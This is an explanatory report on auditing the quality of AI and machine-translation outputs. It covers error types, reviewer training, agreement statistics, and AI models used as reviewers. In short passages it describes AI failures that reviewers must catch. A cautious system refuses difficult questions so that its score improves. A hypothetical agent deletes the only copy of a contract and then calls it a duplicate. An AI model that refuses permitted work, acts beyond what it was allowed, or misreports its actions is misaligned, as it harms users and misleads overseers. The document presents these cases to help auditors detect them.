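For the study behind the toolkit, EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists at 22 public broadcasters reviewed 2,709 answers. Each broadcaster put the same 30 news questions, based on real audience searches, to the free versions of four assistants. The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. They rated the answer as a whole, rather than highlighting words, as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of several criteria, including factual accuracy, support from sources, and context. An inaccuracy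 was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the answers, and 81% had some kind of issue. The published counts give these shares of answers with significant issues:

| Assistant | Factual accuracy | Sourcing | Context | Any significant issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 24% | 10% | 36% |
| Copilot | 18% | 15% | 23% | 37% |
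| Gemini | 14% | 72% | 13% | 76% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 15% | 10% | 30% |

Gemini looks by far the worst in the last column, but it had the fewest answers with significant factual errors. Its main problem was missing, wrong or unverifiable sources. It also did worst on direct quotations, which the journalists assessed in a separate question. Copilot's answers more often lacked the context a reader needs. If the journalists had given only one score for accuracy in the broad sense, the developers of these two assistants would have learned little about what to fix.

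The EBU's press release (2025) gave the headline figure as 45% of "all AI answers", which is too broad. The evidence concerns 30 news questions, each with a request to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. It is also old, since the ChatGPT answers came from GPT-4o. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited these figures in July 2026.

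The journalists in this study checked the answers against their own knowledge instead of a source text. They had to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant wrote it, so that later events would not count against it. They chose "don't know" on factual accuracy for only 41 of the 2,709 answers, or 1.5%. That rate is impressively low, but the organizers had picked questions that the broadcasters had already covered. An auditor whose sample ranges from tax law to organic chemistry can't expect one group of reviewers to do as well.

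In 2022, Dou, Forbes and colleagues published Scarecrow, a list of ten error types for marking text by GPT-3, an early language model. Reviewers could mark a claim as "Needs Google" if they would have to look it up to judge it, and they used a different type for facts they knew to be wrong. A label like "Needs Google" would be useful in an audit, as long as someone later looks up the claims and the report doesn't count them as errors before then.

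Some questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", have no agreed answer that a reviewer can look up in a reference work. Excluding sourcing problems, 40% of answers to that question had significant issues, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. A reviewer can still check whether an answer presents an opinion as fact, attributes it to the wrong person or leaves out an important viewpoint, and the toolkit has an error type for each.

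### Failures with no words to highlight

Nearly every error discussed so far has been a wrong word or claim that a reviewer could select. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) collected a wider range of 297 failures from 12 datasets, which covered tasks such as translation, school mathematics and answering questions from retrieved documents. They described each failure in their own words before grouping similar ones into types.

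In one task, the model had to rewrite offensive sentences politely. Sometimes it refused, replied to the sentence instead of rewriting it, or wrote in English when it should have written in Russian. In the biomedical questions, the largest group of "failures" were answers worded differently from the reference answer, which was a fault in the test. Chirkova and colleagues limited how often the same problem could appear, so the collection shows the variety of failures but not how common each is.

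**Missing content** is the most familiar case. Kasner and colleagues consider span marking unsuitable for omissions, but if there is a source, a reviewer can highlight the missing passage there, as the translation tutorial's tool allows. Deciding which gaps count is harder, because a summary, unlike a translation, should drop most of its source. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of instructions for patients leaving hospital, sensibly counts information as omitted only if it was in the reference text and the patient needed it for safe and effective care. For an open question, someone should list the necessary points before reading the answer, because a fluent answer makes omissions easy to overlook.

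**A wrong conclusion** can follow from mostly correct statements. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* includes a stroke case in which the model identified the relevant details but also invented one, and so recommended the wrong treatment. A reviewer who only marks spans would record one invented detail among several correct ones. The record also needs an entry for whether the recommendation is correct, linked in this case to the invented detail that made it wrong.

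**A faulty chain of reasoning** may contain no false premise. Perplexity, answering a question about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, found nothing about it on the Georgian broadcaster's website, 1tv.ge. It concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, Musk had not made one. The reviewer could highlight both statements and note that the second does not follow from the first. In a long calculation, it is usually enough to mark the first bad step. The later steps will be wrong too, but counting them all would count the same mistake several times.

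**A wrongful refusal** has to be judged as a whole output, against a specification that makes clear which requests the system should accept. It also has to stay in the sample. The EBU and BBC team excluded refusals from the ratings, which made almost no difference because there were only 17 among 3,113 questions. Excluding them would be a serious mistake with a more cautious system, because refusing every difficult question would improve its score.

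**Bad advice in sound prose** is harder to catch. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about an eviction notice. The answer explains the law correctly, calmly and helpfully, but suggests waiting for the landlord's next letter when the deadline for a reply is in three days. A reviewer will find nothing to mark unless they know about the deadline. If they do, they can highlight the suggestion, but the useful part of the record is a note of what the tenant should have done instead. Catching this kind of failure requires a reviewer who could have given the advice themselves, and who has preferably written down their own recommendation before reading the chatbot's.

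**An AI agent's actions** can contain errors that its text doesn't show. If someone asks an agent to tidy a shared folder and it deletes the only copy of a contract, its closing message might still list the deleted files accurately. The reviewer needs the agent's log, and can mark an entry in it the way a translation reviewer marks a phrase. The reviewer should also record what the user had permitted and whether anyone can undo the action. If the closing message describes the contract as a duplicate, the reviewer should mark that as a second error, in the text.

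Most of these records mark particular places in the output and also judge it as a whole. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* does this for software that writes up medical consultations. The study counted errors by type, and a doctor rated each summary from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as clarity and clinical usefulness, while listening to the recording. ESA also gives an overall score, from 0 to 100, but a single number can't show whether an answer was hard to read or recommended the wrong drug.

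### Criteria written for each task

Another approach is to write down what each answer should contain instead of using a general list of errors. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), for example, doctors wrote separate criteria for each of 5,000 health conversations, with points for what a good answer does and deductions for what it shouldn't do. An AI model checks an answer against each criterion, and the score is the answer's points as a share of the maximum.

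This solves several of the problems above. For the tenant's question, one criterion could be "tells the tenant to reply within three days". An answer fails if it leaves out the deadline, recommends waiting or refuses to help, and the reviewer doesn't have to find any words to highlight. Experts do most of their work before the review, so a less specialized reviewer or an AI model can apply the criteria.

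*Forcing the fit*, an article from the translation software company Phrase, argues that automated review should not aim to evaluate translations as trained reviewers do. Its author spent eight years building systems to do that, but now considers it the wrong goal. A model using a full error typology must make fine distinctions on which even experts disagree. A short typology is easier to apply, but it can leave out things that the customer cares about.

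The article's example is a company that sells subscriptions in a new market. A renewal date in a confusing format, a slightly wrong connotation for "free trial" and a pushy payment reminder might each be a minor error or no error at all. Together, they could persuade subscribers to cancel. Phrase therefore proposes checking each text against the client's standards, such as its style guide and approved terminology.

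The article is a vendor's case for a new product, Quality Profiles, which is replacing the company's earlier automated tool, and it gives no test results for the new product. Part of the criticism applies only to careless use of MQM, since a project manager can fit the error types to the customer's concerns. The point about combinations of errors is stronger, because a reviewer who marks one span at a time has no natural place to record that three small faults on the same payment page add up to a large one. A criterion such as "a customer can tell what they will pay and when" covers all three.

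Criteria can also miss errors that their writers didn't anticipate. For example, nobody writing criteria for text about a Dubai hotel would include "does not promise a view of New Jersey". A general criterion like "contains no false claims" would cover this error, but the reviewer would again have to read every sentence and decide what counts as false. A list of error types at least directs reviewers to the whole text, including parts where nobody expected errors.

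Fixed error types also make results comparable. In the BBC's first study of AI assistants, 51% of the answers had significant issues, and in the second the figure for the BBC's own answers was 37%. The team compared only measures used in both rounds. If the BBC had written new criteria for every question, the figure might have fallen only because the new criteria were easier to satisfy. Even with fixed measures, part of the fall may be due to easier questions, because the second round probably had fewer about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

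Other organizations can reuse fixed types too. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* describes a Japanese hospital that applied Asgari and colleagues' severity criteria to its own AI summaries. Reviewers found 19 hallucinations and classed 10 (53%) as major, compared with 44% in the original study. With only 19 errors, that difference means little. Five of the 6 fabrications were major, compared with 5 of the other 13 hallucinations, so fabrications are probably the first errors to investigate.

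An auditor can use both approaches. Criteria are better for checking what an answer must contain and conclude, and a short list of error types is better for recording anything else wrong with it. If each failed criterion also gets an error type, the results can go into the same table. The tenant's missing deadline would then count as an omission, alongside a missing allergy in a medical summary. Comparisons between tasks would still be rough, because reviewers have more chances to record an omission in a task with ten criteria for necessary content than in a task with two.

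## Choosing, training and checking reviewers

An audit's results depend on who applies the error types or criteria, whichever ones the auditor chooses. In *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, Lommel, Popović and Burchardt gave several professional translators the same 150 translated sentences, error types and guidelines. Of the four who checked translations from Spanish into English, one marked 98 errors and another marked 255. If a client had hired only one of them, its view of the translations would have depended heavily on which one it hired.

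Translation companies try to narrow such gaps through reviewer calibration, the training and checks that bring reviewers to apply the same standard.

### From applicant to working reviewer

Anyone can organize a review by following *A Tutorial on Translation Quality Evaluation*, but a professional translator has to do the marking. A job title is weak evidence of skill, so careful organizers also test applicants. For the RATE experiment, Popov and colleagues considered only professional translators with a relevant degree and substantial experience. Applicants corrected translations in a test that required them to check facts and read the context, then had an interview, and thirteen were accepted.

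New reviewers then practise on shared examples, such as the 150 sentences in the Spanish–English study. The organizers chose sentences that needed only one to three corrections, because errors in worse sentences overlap and are hard to tell apart. The reviewers worked from written guidelines and a webinar, and the organizers encouraged them to ask questions.

When several reviewers have marked the same set, they can compare their marks and discuss the differences. One Spanish sentence in the study shows why this is useful. The translation said that a student *había sido* ("had been") to Eton, when it should have said *había ido* ("had gone"). One reviewer marked *sido* and another marked *había sido*. They had noticed the same error, and a rule about how many words to highlight would settle the difference. Later in the sentence, the translation used *es* for "you're", which is normally wrong,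 and two of the three reviewers missed it. No rule would have helped, because they needed to read more carefully. The type of error was also debatable, because *es* could be a mistranslation, an omission or a grammatical error, depending on how polite the speaker meant to be. For doubtful cases like this, the guidelines had a rule much like SAE J2450's.

Someone has to write these decisions down. Otherwise the group develops private conventions, as the coders of European summits did. Outsiders could not reproduce those coders' agreement from the published definitions.

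A single training session may achieve little. *Lessons Learned* (Lemos, 2023) reports that some reviewers at Unbabel kept choosing the wrong error types after the company changed its typology in 2022. Lemos identified the most confusing types, wrote a training course of questions about them, and compared six reviewers' work before and after they took it. The course did not reliably improve their work. This is weak evidence, since the test had only six people and no comparison group. Still, Lemos's suggestion to put the guidance in the reviewing tool, where reviewers can see it as they work, seems sensible.

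After training, managers can keep checking reviewers by mixing control items, which are cases with a known answer, into the normal work. A planted error, like the Hudson River view in the hotel study, shows whether a reviewer is paying attention. If reviewers are correcting someone else's marks, managers can also plant a false mark to see whether they remove it.

Translators also check reviewers by objecting to marks that seem wrong. The reviewer can withdraw or defend the mark, and if the two still disagree, a third linguist decides, a process the industry calls arbitration. In a webinar summarized by Smartling, Valérie Dehant also recommended arbitration for disagreements between reviewers, since conflicting labels make poor training data for AI models.

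Sometimes the dispute is about the whole score, and the company pays for a second review. Gladkoff, Han and Nenadic (2023), in *Student's t-Distribution*, describe a real project where the first review gave 76.85, the second gave 81.99 and the pass mark was 80. The average is 79.42 and the standard deviation is 3.63. With only two scores, an 80% confidence interval extends 3.078 × 3.63 ÷ √2 = 7.91 points either side of the average, from 71.5 to 87.3. They call the result a borderline fail because the average is below 80. But nearly half of the interval is above 80, so the two reviews hardly settle whether the translation passes. An arbiter would probably learn more by examining the disputed marks than by averaging the totals.

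Arbitration mostly corrects false marks, because translators have good reason to contest an unfair mark but little reason to point out an error that the reviewer missed.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases where two reviewers give the same verdict. It is misleading when errors are rare, because reviewers who find hardly anything will agree on nearly every text. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

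α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers each decide whether ten answers contain a major error. Both find an error in two answers and no error in six, and they disagree about the other two. Observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. Together they gave 20 verdicts, 6 of "error" and 14 of "no error". The probability that two verdicts drawn at random from these 20 differ is 2 × 6 × 14 ÷ (20 × 19) = 0.44. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.55, although the reviewers agreed on 80% of the answers.

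An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Reporting Scores and Agreement for Error Annotation Tasks* (Popović and Belz, 2022) gives the customary thresholds as 0.667 for acceptable agreement and 0.8 for strong.

Now suppose the reviewers check 100 answers. They both find a major error in one, disagree about two and find nothing in the other 97. They agree on 98% of the answers, but alpha is only 0.49, and one more disagreement would lower it to 0.39. A practice set for reviewers should therefore contain far more serious errors than ordinary work does, or nobody can tell whether the reviewers agree about such errors.

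**Span F1** measures how much reviewers' highlights overlap. In the version that counts characters, it is twice the number of characters both reviewers marked, divided by the sum of the characters each marked. If one reviewer highlights "draw up" (7 characters) and another highlights "draw up constituencies" (22), the score is 2 × 7 ÷ (7 + 22) = 0.48. If one also calls the error minor and the other major, the shared characters count for half and the score falls to 0.24. Reviewers can therefore have a low span F1 even when they largely agree about what is wrong.

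**Pairwise ranking agreement** ignores the location of errors. For each pair of translations of the same text, it records whether each reviewer's marks make the first better, the second better or the two equal:

agreement = (pairs ranked the same way + pairs tied for both reviewers) ÷ all pairs

This measure does not correct for chance. Two reviewers who ranked translations at random and never recorded a tie would score about 0.5.

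Reviewers can look reliable by one measure of agreement and unreliable by another. In Popović and Belz's study, four people checked a Croatian translation of "Wayne's World is hardly a plot driven film". Two marked the two words of the film's title, a third marked the two words for "plot driven", and the fourth marked nothing. If agreement is measured by the number of words marked, the third person agreed perfectly with the first two, although they had objected to different parts of the sentence. Across the whole collection, alpha for these counts was 0.705, which is acceptable by the usual standard. Lommel and colleagues instead compared error types word by word in their 150-sentence study, using Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two reviewers, and the average was 0.30. Because the two studies measured agreement differently, the gap between these figures is little evidence of which group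 of reviewers was better.

### Professionals against crowd workers

Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since reviewers can share the same mistaken preference. The best-known evidence comes from WMT's 2020 evaluation, in which crowd workers rated the translations into English and a mix of researchers and translators rated those into German. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, then had professional translators review the leading systems' output again using MQM, with three translators for each segment. They also had crowd workers and other professionals rate the output on a scale from 0 to 6.

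The translations included several by humans. For two of these, the rankings were as follows:

| Human translation | WMT's ratings | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two from Chinese into English | 9th of 9 | 7th of 10 | 2nd of 10 | 2nd of 10 |
| A deliberately reworded one from English into German | 10th of 10 | 5th of 10 | 3rd of 10 | 3rd of 10 |

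The middle two columns are the most informative because they use the same scale and differ only in the reviewers. Linguists had written the German translation by rewording an existing one as much as they could. Crowd workers apparently preferred literal translations, which are easier to compare with the original, while professionals could see that the freer wording was correct.

The machine translation systems are long out of date, so the human translators' lead over them is only of historical interest. The results are still useful for showing how much the choice of reviewers mattered. Professionals using the simple scale ranked the systems in much the same order as professionals using MQM, although MQM separated close competitors more clearly.

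### Slower reviewers who mark more

Popov and colleagues suspected that WMT's more recent reviewers worked too fast to notice subtle errors. They took 497 English segments from WMT's 2024 data, each with eight Russian translations, and had two new groups review the translations. One group, made up of thirteen professionals, used RATE. The other, a comparison group, kept WMT's simpler ESA protocol but had to meet stricter requirements. Its members had to be native Russian speakers with verified advanced English, but they did not need a translation degree.

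| Reviewers | Protocol | Median time per segment | Errors per segment | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's | ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Comparison group | ESA | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Professional translators | RATE | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 | 2.59 |

(The professionals' total also includes 0.33 negligible or arguable errors per segment.)

The professionals took 11 times as long as WMT's reviewers and marked seven times as many errors. At each group's median speed, 1,000 segments would take one professional about 105 hours and one WMT reviewer about nine and a half.

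The comparison group used the same basic protocol as WMT, but its members marked five times as many errors as WMT's reviewers. They also marked nearly as many major errors as the professionals did, in well under half the time. Popov and colleagues conclude that choosing the right reviewers may matter more than choosing the right protocol. That is plausible, but the comparison group also had extra examples in its guidelines and spent four times as long on each segment as WMT's reviewers, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from skill.

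It is also unclear how many of the extra marks were real errors. They made the translation systems easier to tell apart, which is some evidence that they were real. WMT's overall scores for these segments divided the eight translations into two statistically distinct groups, while the comparison group's scores gave six and the professionals' gave seven. Random false marks would have blurred the differences. However, reviewers who consistently marked some harmless turn of phrase as an error could separate the systems just as well as reviewers who marked real errors.

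The professionals' marks covered 90% of those by WMT's reviewers. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the professionals found the same errors and many more, because the calculation counts a segment where WMT's reviewers marked nothing as complete overlap. WMT's reviewers marked an average of 0.65 errors per segment, so they must have marked nothing in at least 35% of the segments. Within the comparison group, the overlap between two reviewers was 59%, so many marks had only one person's support.

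Another team treated heavy marking as a fault. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) excluded a Chinese–English reviewer who had marked far more errors than the others and whose scores had an unusual distribution, which removed 157 of their 377 segments. Neither team had an independent expert judge a random sample of the extra marks, which would have directly tested whether the heavy marker was diligent or fussy.

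The choice of reviewers matters whenever a score has to meet a fixed limit. Under the standard penalties, the human translation in the RATE experiment received 0.99 points per segment from WMT's reviewers and 9.38 from the professionals, so no single pass mark could suit both groups.

The experiment covered one language pair. Its authors work for Yandex and Together AI, and one of the eight translations came from Yandex's own system. That system came fifth in overall score with both WMT's reviewers and the professionals, so the new reviews show no obvious bias towards it.

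### Whether disagreement averages out

Lommel and colleagues' 2024 paper treats disagreement between reviewers as normal, in a section titled "Low IRR is not a bug, but a feature" (IRR is inter-rater reliability, or how much reviewers agree). The paper argues that even well-qualified linguists will disagree about single sentences, because language is ambiguous and readers bring different backgrounds to a text. It adds that trained linguists tend to agree over larger samples.

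There is good evidence that reviewers agree more about how translation systems rank when they judge many documents rather than one. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) compared how pairs of professional reviewers ranked the same systems, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On single documents, the average was 0.40 for English–German and 0.29 for English–Chinese. Over all the documents that two reviewers shared, it rose to 0.69 and 0.85.

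But averaging only removes some kinds of disagreement. A reviewer's score for a text can be broken down like this:

score = true quality + bias shared by all reviewers + this reviewer's own bias + random error

If one reviewer reads 100 times as many texts, the typical random error in their average score shrinks to a tenth of its size, but their own harshness or leniency and any bias they share with other reviewers stay the same. Hiring more reviewers reduces the effect of individual harshness or leniency, but not of a shared bias. If all the reviewers prefer literal translations, adding more with the same preference will make the average look more certain without correcting it.

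Some reviewers can be much harsher than others. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese–English data, each of the six professionals reviewed about 10,000 segments, with the same number from each system. The most lenient averaged 3.50 penalty points per segment and the harshest averaged 6.27. They did not all read the same documents, which may explain a little of the gap, but with so many segments, random error should be very small. The eight machine translation systems differed much less, from 5.03 points for the best to 5.85 for the worst. If the harshest reviewer had checked only the best system and the most lenient only the worst, the worst system would probably have scored better than the best.

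Disagreement between reviewers is only partly inherent in language. Much of it seems to be ordinary oversight, which better working methods can reduce, because reviewers also disagree with themselves. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, professionals who returned to their own finished work added 30% more marks in Chinese–English and 41% more in English–German, and deleted about a tenth of the old ones. Song and colleagues looked at wording that appeared in two translations of the same text. When a reviewer had marked an error in that wording, the marks in the two translations matched only 27% of the time in Chinese–English and 45% in English–German. Context can make the same words right in one sentence and wrong in another, but that can hardly explain most of these mismatches.

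### Remedies and their measured effects

One remedy is re-annotation, where a reviewer corrects and adds to a finished set of marks, either their own or a colleague's. The two-stage experiment compared sets of marks made by different people, so the sets could not agree merely because one person had copied the other. Another remedy is side-by-side review, where the reviewer sees two translations of the same text together and marks the errors in both. This makes it easier to notice an error that only one translation contains.

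| Remedy | Measure | Languages | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-annotation | Character F1 between reviewers | Chinese–English | 0.31–0.32 | 0.36–0.37 |
| Re-annotation | Character F1 between reviewers | English–German | 0.32–0.35 | 0.38–0.39 |
| Re-annotation | Pairwise ranking agreement | Chinese–English | 0.53–0.54 | 0.57 |
| Re-annotation | Pairwise ranking agreement | English–German | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |
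| Side-by-side review | Alpha for which translation is better | Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Side-by-side review | Alpha for which translation is better | English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Side-by-side review | Same words marked in both translations | Chinese–English | 27% | 68% |
| Side-by-side review | Same words marked in both translations | English–German | 45% | 79% |

The gains from re-annotation were modest given that it requires a second pass through every text, and they came mostly from finding missed errors. Some of the increase in F1 may come from chance overlap, which rises when two people each highlight more of a text.

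Side-by-side review made individual reviewers much more consistent, but agreement between reviewers was still far below the usual threshold of 0.667. Part of the improvement may have come from rereading, because the same people had reviewed the same translations one at a time in 2023 and side by side in 2024. Song and colleagues also tried asking reviewers only which translation was better, without having them mark errors. They estimate that this costs about a third less than ordinary MQM. It ranked the systems similarly, but produced more ties and no record of what was wrong.

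*MQM Re-Annotation* reports a test of how far reviewers trust existing error marks. The team labelled random words as major errors in places where three earlier reviewers had found nothing wrong. On average, reviewers left 13% of these false marks untouched in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. The medians were lower, at 9% and 14%, but one English–German reviewer left 79%. A manager who looked only at that reviewer's output would have seen a plausible number of errors and nothing obviously wrong. The test used one document per language.

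The cheapest way to make comparisons between systems more reliable is to assign reviewers carefully. Riley and colleagues simulated many evaluations from nearly 140,000 real segment reviews and measured how often a repeat evaluation would confirm every significant difference found in the first. For English–German, giving all the translations of a document to the same reviewer roughly doubled this rate compared with assigning them without restriction. A harsh reviewer is then harsh to every system, so the bias cancels out. If the work has already been assigned badly, rescaling each reviewer's scores to the same average and spread helps. With a fixed budget, having one person review each document was also better than having two people review half as many.

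These results apply only to rankings. Stable assignment can't show whether a system's average is 3.5 points or 6.3, and rescaling removes the difference between a harsh reviewer and a lenient one without showing which was right.

### Reviewers for AI outputs

Most of this carries over to an audit of answers, summaries or reports. Reviewers can practise on shared examples, mark the same set of outputs and discuss where their marks differ. If the audit compares two versions of a model, the same person can review both versions' answers to each question, preferably side by side and without knowing which version produced which answer. A claim that appears in only one answer will be easier to notice, but an error that appears in both will still be just as easy to miss.

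The qualification test has to change, because a good linguist may know nothing about eviction law. Applicants could review several answers that specialists have already checked, including some with errors only a specialist would catch and some that are correct but look odd to a layperson. The correct ones matter because of what happened with the reworded German translation. Reviewers who don't know the subject may all prefer the familiar or confident answer, and their agreement will look like reliability. Where specialists are scarce, they can write the test, settle disputed cases and check a random sample of the other reviewers' work.

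An audit also has no translator to object to unfair marks. A chatbot's developer could do this, but it would have an interest in contesting every serious finding and, like a translator, no reason to report missed errors. The auditor can instead ask a second reviewer to argue against each major mark, and send any unresolved disputes to an arbiter. Because contesting marks can't uncover errors that nobody marked, the second reviewer should also read a random sample of the outputs that the first reviewer passed.

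A reviewer's harshness is a bigger problem in an audit than in a comparison of systems, because auditors usually make a claim about the actual error rate. To guard against this, they can keep a fixed set of old outputs and mix some of them into each new round. If this year's reviewers mark 30% more errors than last year's in the same old outputs, a similar rise in the new ones is probably due to the reviewers rather than the system. The set has to stay secret and be large enough that reviewers don't recognize it.

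Double review of even part of the sample also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose two reviewers, working separately, find 20 and 15 serious errors in the same outputs, and an arbiter confirms that all of them are real and that 10 are the same. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, or two-thirds. If the first reviewer's 20 errors are also two-thirds of the total, there are about 30 errors. The two reviewers found 25 between them, so they missed about five. This assumes that every error is equally easy to notice. Both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, so the true total is probably higher.

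## AI models as reviewers

One person working at the speed of the professionals in the RATE experiment would need more than 100 hours to review 1,000 segments. An automated reviewer, which is an AI model or trained metric that marks errors or scores text, can do the same work for a few dollars. Researchers disagree about whether its marks are good enough. In October 2026, one team concluded that language models are not yet a reliable substitute for human reviewers, while another reported that the models find errors as well as experts do.

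### From prompt to score

The usual method is to give a general-purpose language model much the same instructions a human reviewer would get. Two early versions from 2023, GEMBA-MQM and AutoMQM, prompted language models with MQM-style instructions and a few worked examples.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, by Almaghout, Federmann and Gao of Apple, gives its prompts in full. The MQM prompt contains the original, the translation, definitions of major and minor errors, and short definitions of 21 error types. The model must return a list in a fixed format that a program can read. Each entry gives the error type, the severity, the faulty words, the positions of their first and last characters, and whether they are in the original or the translation. For the false friend in "Several principles were retained", the entry would list mistranslation, major, "retained",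 characters 24 to 31, translation. If the model finds no errors, it returns an empty list.

A program then checks the entries, because language models count characters badly. In the Apple study, at least 80% of the positions did not match the quoted words. The program searched the text for those words and used their first appearance, which marks the wrong place if a word appears twice and only the second use is an error. Finally, the program adds up the usual penalty points, except that a punctuation error counts for only 0.1. Under ESA, the model assigns the score itself.

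*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that checks accuracy, fluency and consistency in separate passes and then merges the results. If no errors remain after the merge, the segment counts as error-free. FACET leaves some inconsistencies out of its list of error spans because they involve several distant places in a document and have no single position. An AI answer that contradicts itself three paragraphs later would be hard to mark for the same reason.

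In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested two small Qwen3 models and found that listing more error types in the prompt led the models to find more real errors but also raise more false alarms. They got better results by training a separate component to choose which types to show for each text.

### Better at ranking systems than at finding errors

WMT runs a yearly contest for automated reviewers. The 2025 edition covered 16 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares the entries with human reviewers. In one part of the contest, the entries gave each segment a quality score. The organizers measured how closely the order of these scores matched the human order, both for whole translation systems and for different translations of the same segment. On both measures, 1 is a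 perfect match.

| Automated reviewer | How it works | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of one segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | General-purpose model with a prompt | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | General-purpose model with a prompt | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's o3, with a human translation for comparison | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | Measures similarity in meaning to a human translation | 0.791 | 0.558 |
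| chrF | Counts character sequences shared with a human translation | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| Sentinel-cand | Sees only the translation, not the original | 0.572 | 0.494 |

Language models were best at ranking translation systems, but on single segments they did worse than chrF, a simple formula from 2015. GPT-4.1 did no better than Sentinel-cand, which can't measure accuracy because it scores a translation without using the original. The organizers were surprised that the simple metrics did so well and could not fully explain it, though they had deliberately chosen long and difficult texts.

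Metrics like chrF are little help to someone auditing a chatbot, because they need a good human-written text for comparison. Their accuracy at ranking translation systems was about 0.15 lower in language pairs with poor human translations than in pairs with good ones.

In another part of the contest, entries had to mark the location and severity of each error. The best entry averaged 13.5 out of 100 on the character version of span F1, compared with 47.5 for a second set of human marks. The human figure ranged from 12 in English–Japanese to 93 in English–Maasai. Many of the Maasai translations were so bad that people marked the whole segment, which is easy to agree on. In Japanese, the best entry scored 10, nearly matching the second set of human marks, but in Italian it scored 12 against 31.

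The human figures may also be too high. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) notes that both sets of marks for a translation could have come from the same person. People probably agree with themselves more than with others.

### Minor errors, rare errors and the wrong dialect

The Apple study shows which errors the models miss. Almaghout and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on three collections of marked translations: WMT's MQM data from 2023, WMT's ESA data from 2025, and a private set of web pages in 70 language pairs. At least two people had marked each text, so the team could compare how closely the models agreed with people and how closely people agreed with each other.

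The table gives F1 scores for the two MQM collections. Two marks match if they share at least one character, and in every row except the first and last they must also have the same type or severity.

| Errors | WMT 2023: two people | WMT 2023: model and person | 70 language pairs: two people | 70 language pairs: model and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.36 | 0.23–0.33 |
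| Major | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 | 0.20 | 0.10–0.24 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.27 | 0.15–0.19 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 | 0.29 | 0.12–0.30 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 | 0.24 | 0.02–0.20 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.11–0.21 | 0.18 | 0.07–0.13 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.01–0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.18 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.08–0.10 |
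| Segments with no error | 0.10 | 0.00–0.15 | 0.18 | 0.00–0.15 |

The best models came close to people on major errors and mistranslations, and sometimes did slightly better. They were much worse on minor errors, and on the WMT data they scored zero on several rare error types. Missing commas hardly matter in an audit concerned with harm, but omissions do, and three of the four models were poor at finding them.

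Human agreement on scores was also low, falling below the usual threshold of 0.667 for nearly every language pair. In 20 of the 32 pairs that did not involve English, Gemini agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other, mainly because the people hardly agreed at all. Almaghout and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that a model can replace people in such cases, but they found that these comparisons can help a manager decide which human marks to check. For Hindi and Thai, Gemini agreed much better with one set of human marks than with the other, which suggests that something was wrong with one of the sets.

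The models did worst on translations into Egyptian Arabic, about 60% of which were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human raters agreed almost perfectly in giving these a zero. The models gave them high scores because the meaning was right, although they were instructed to give zero for the wrong language variant. Entries in the WMT contest had similar trouble. In the organizers' test of how well each entry could identify disastrous translations into Egyptian Arabic, Claude 4 had an F1 score of 77%. A baseline given only the English original scored 76%, about the same as labeling every translation a disaster.

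### Expert-level results

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), the more favourable study, comes from a team mostly at Yandex. It introduces an automated reviewer called ORBIT and tests it on 600 English–Russian translations. Three professional translators independently marked each translation under the RATE protocol. The study used two translators' marks as the standard and measured how closely the third translator and the automated reviewers matched them.

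| Reviewer | Experts' errors found | Marks that matched an expert's | F1 | Experts' major errors found | Cost per 10,000 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5 | 65.3% | $48,920 |
| Non-specialists with good English | 39.3% | 47.1% | 42.8 | 55.7% | $6,500 |
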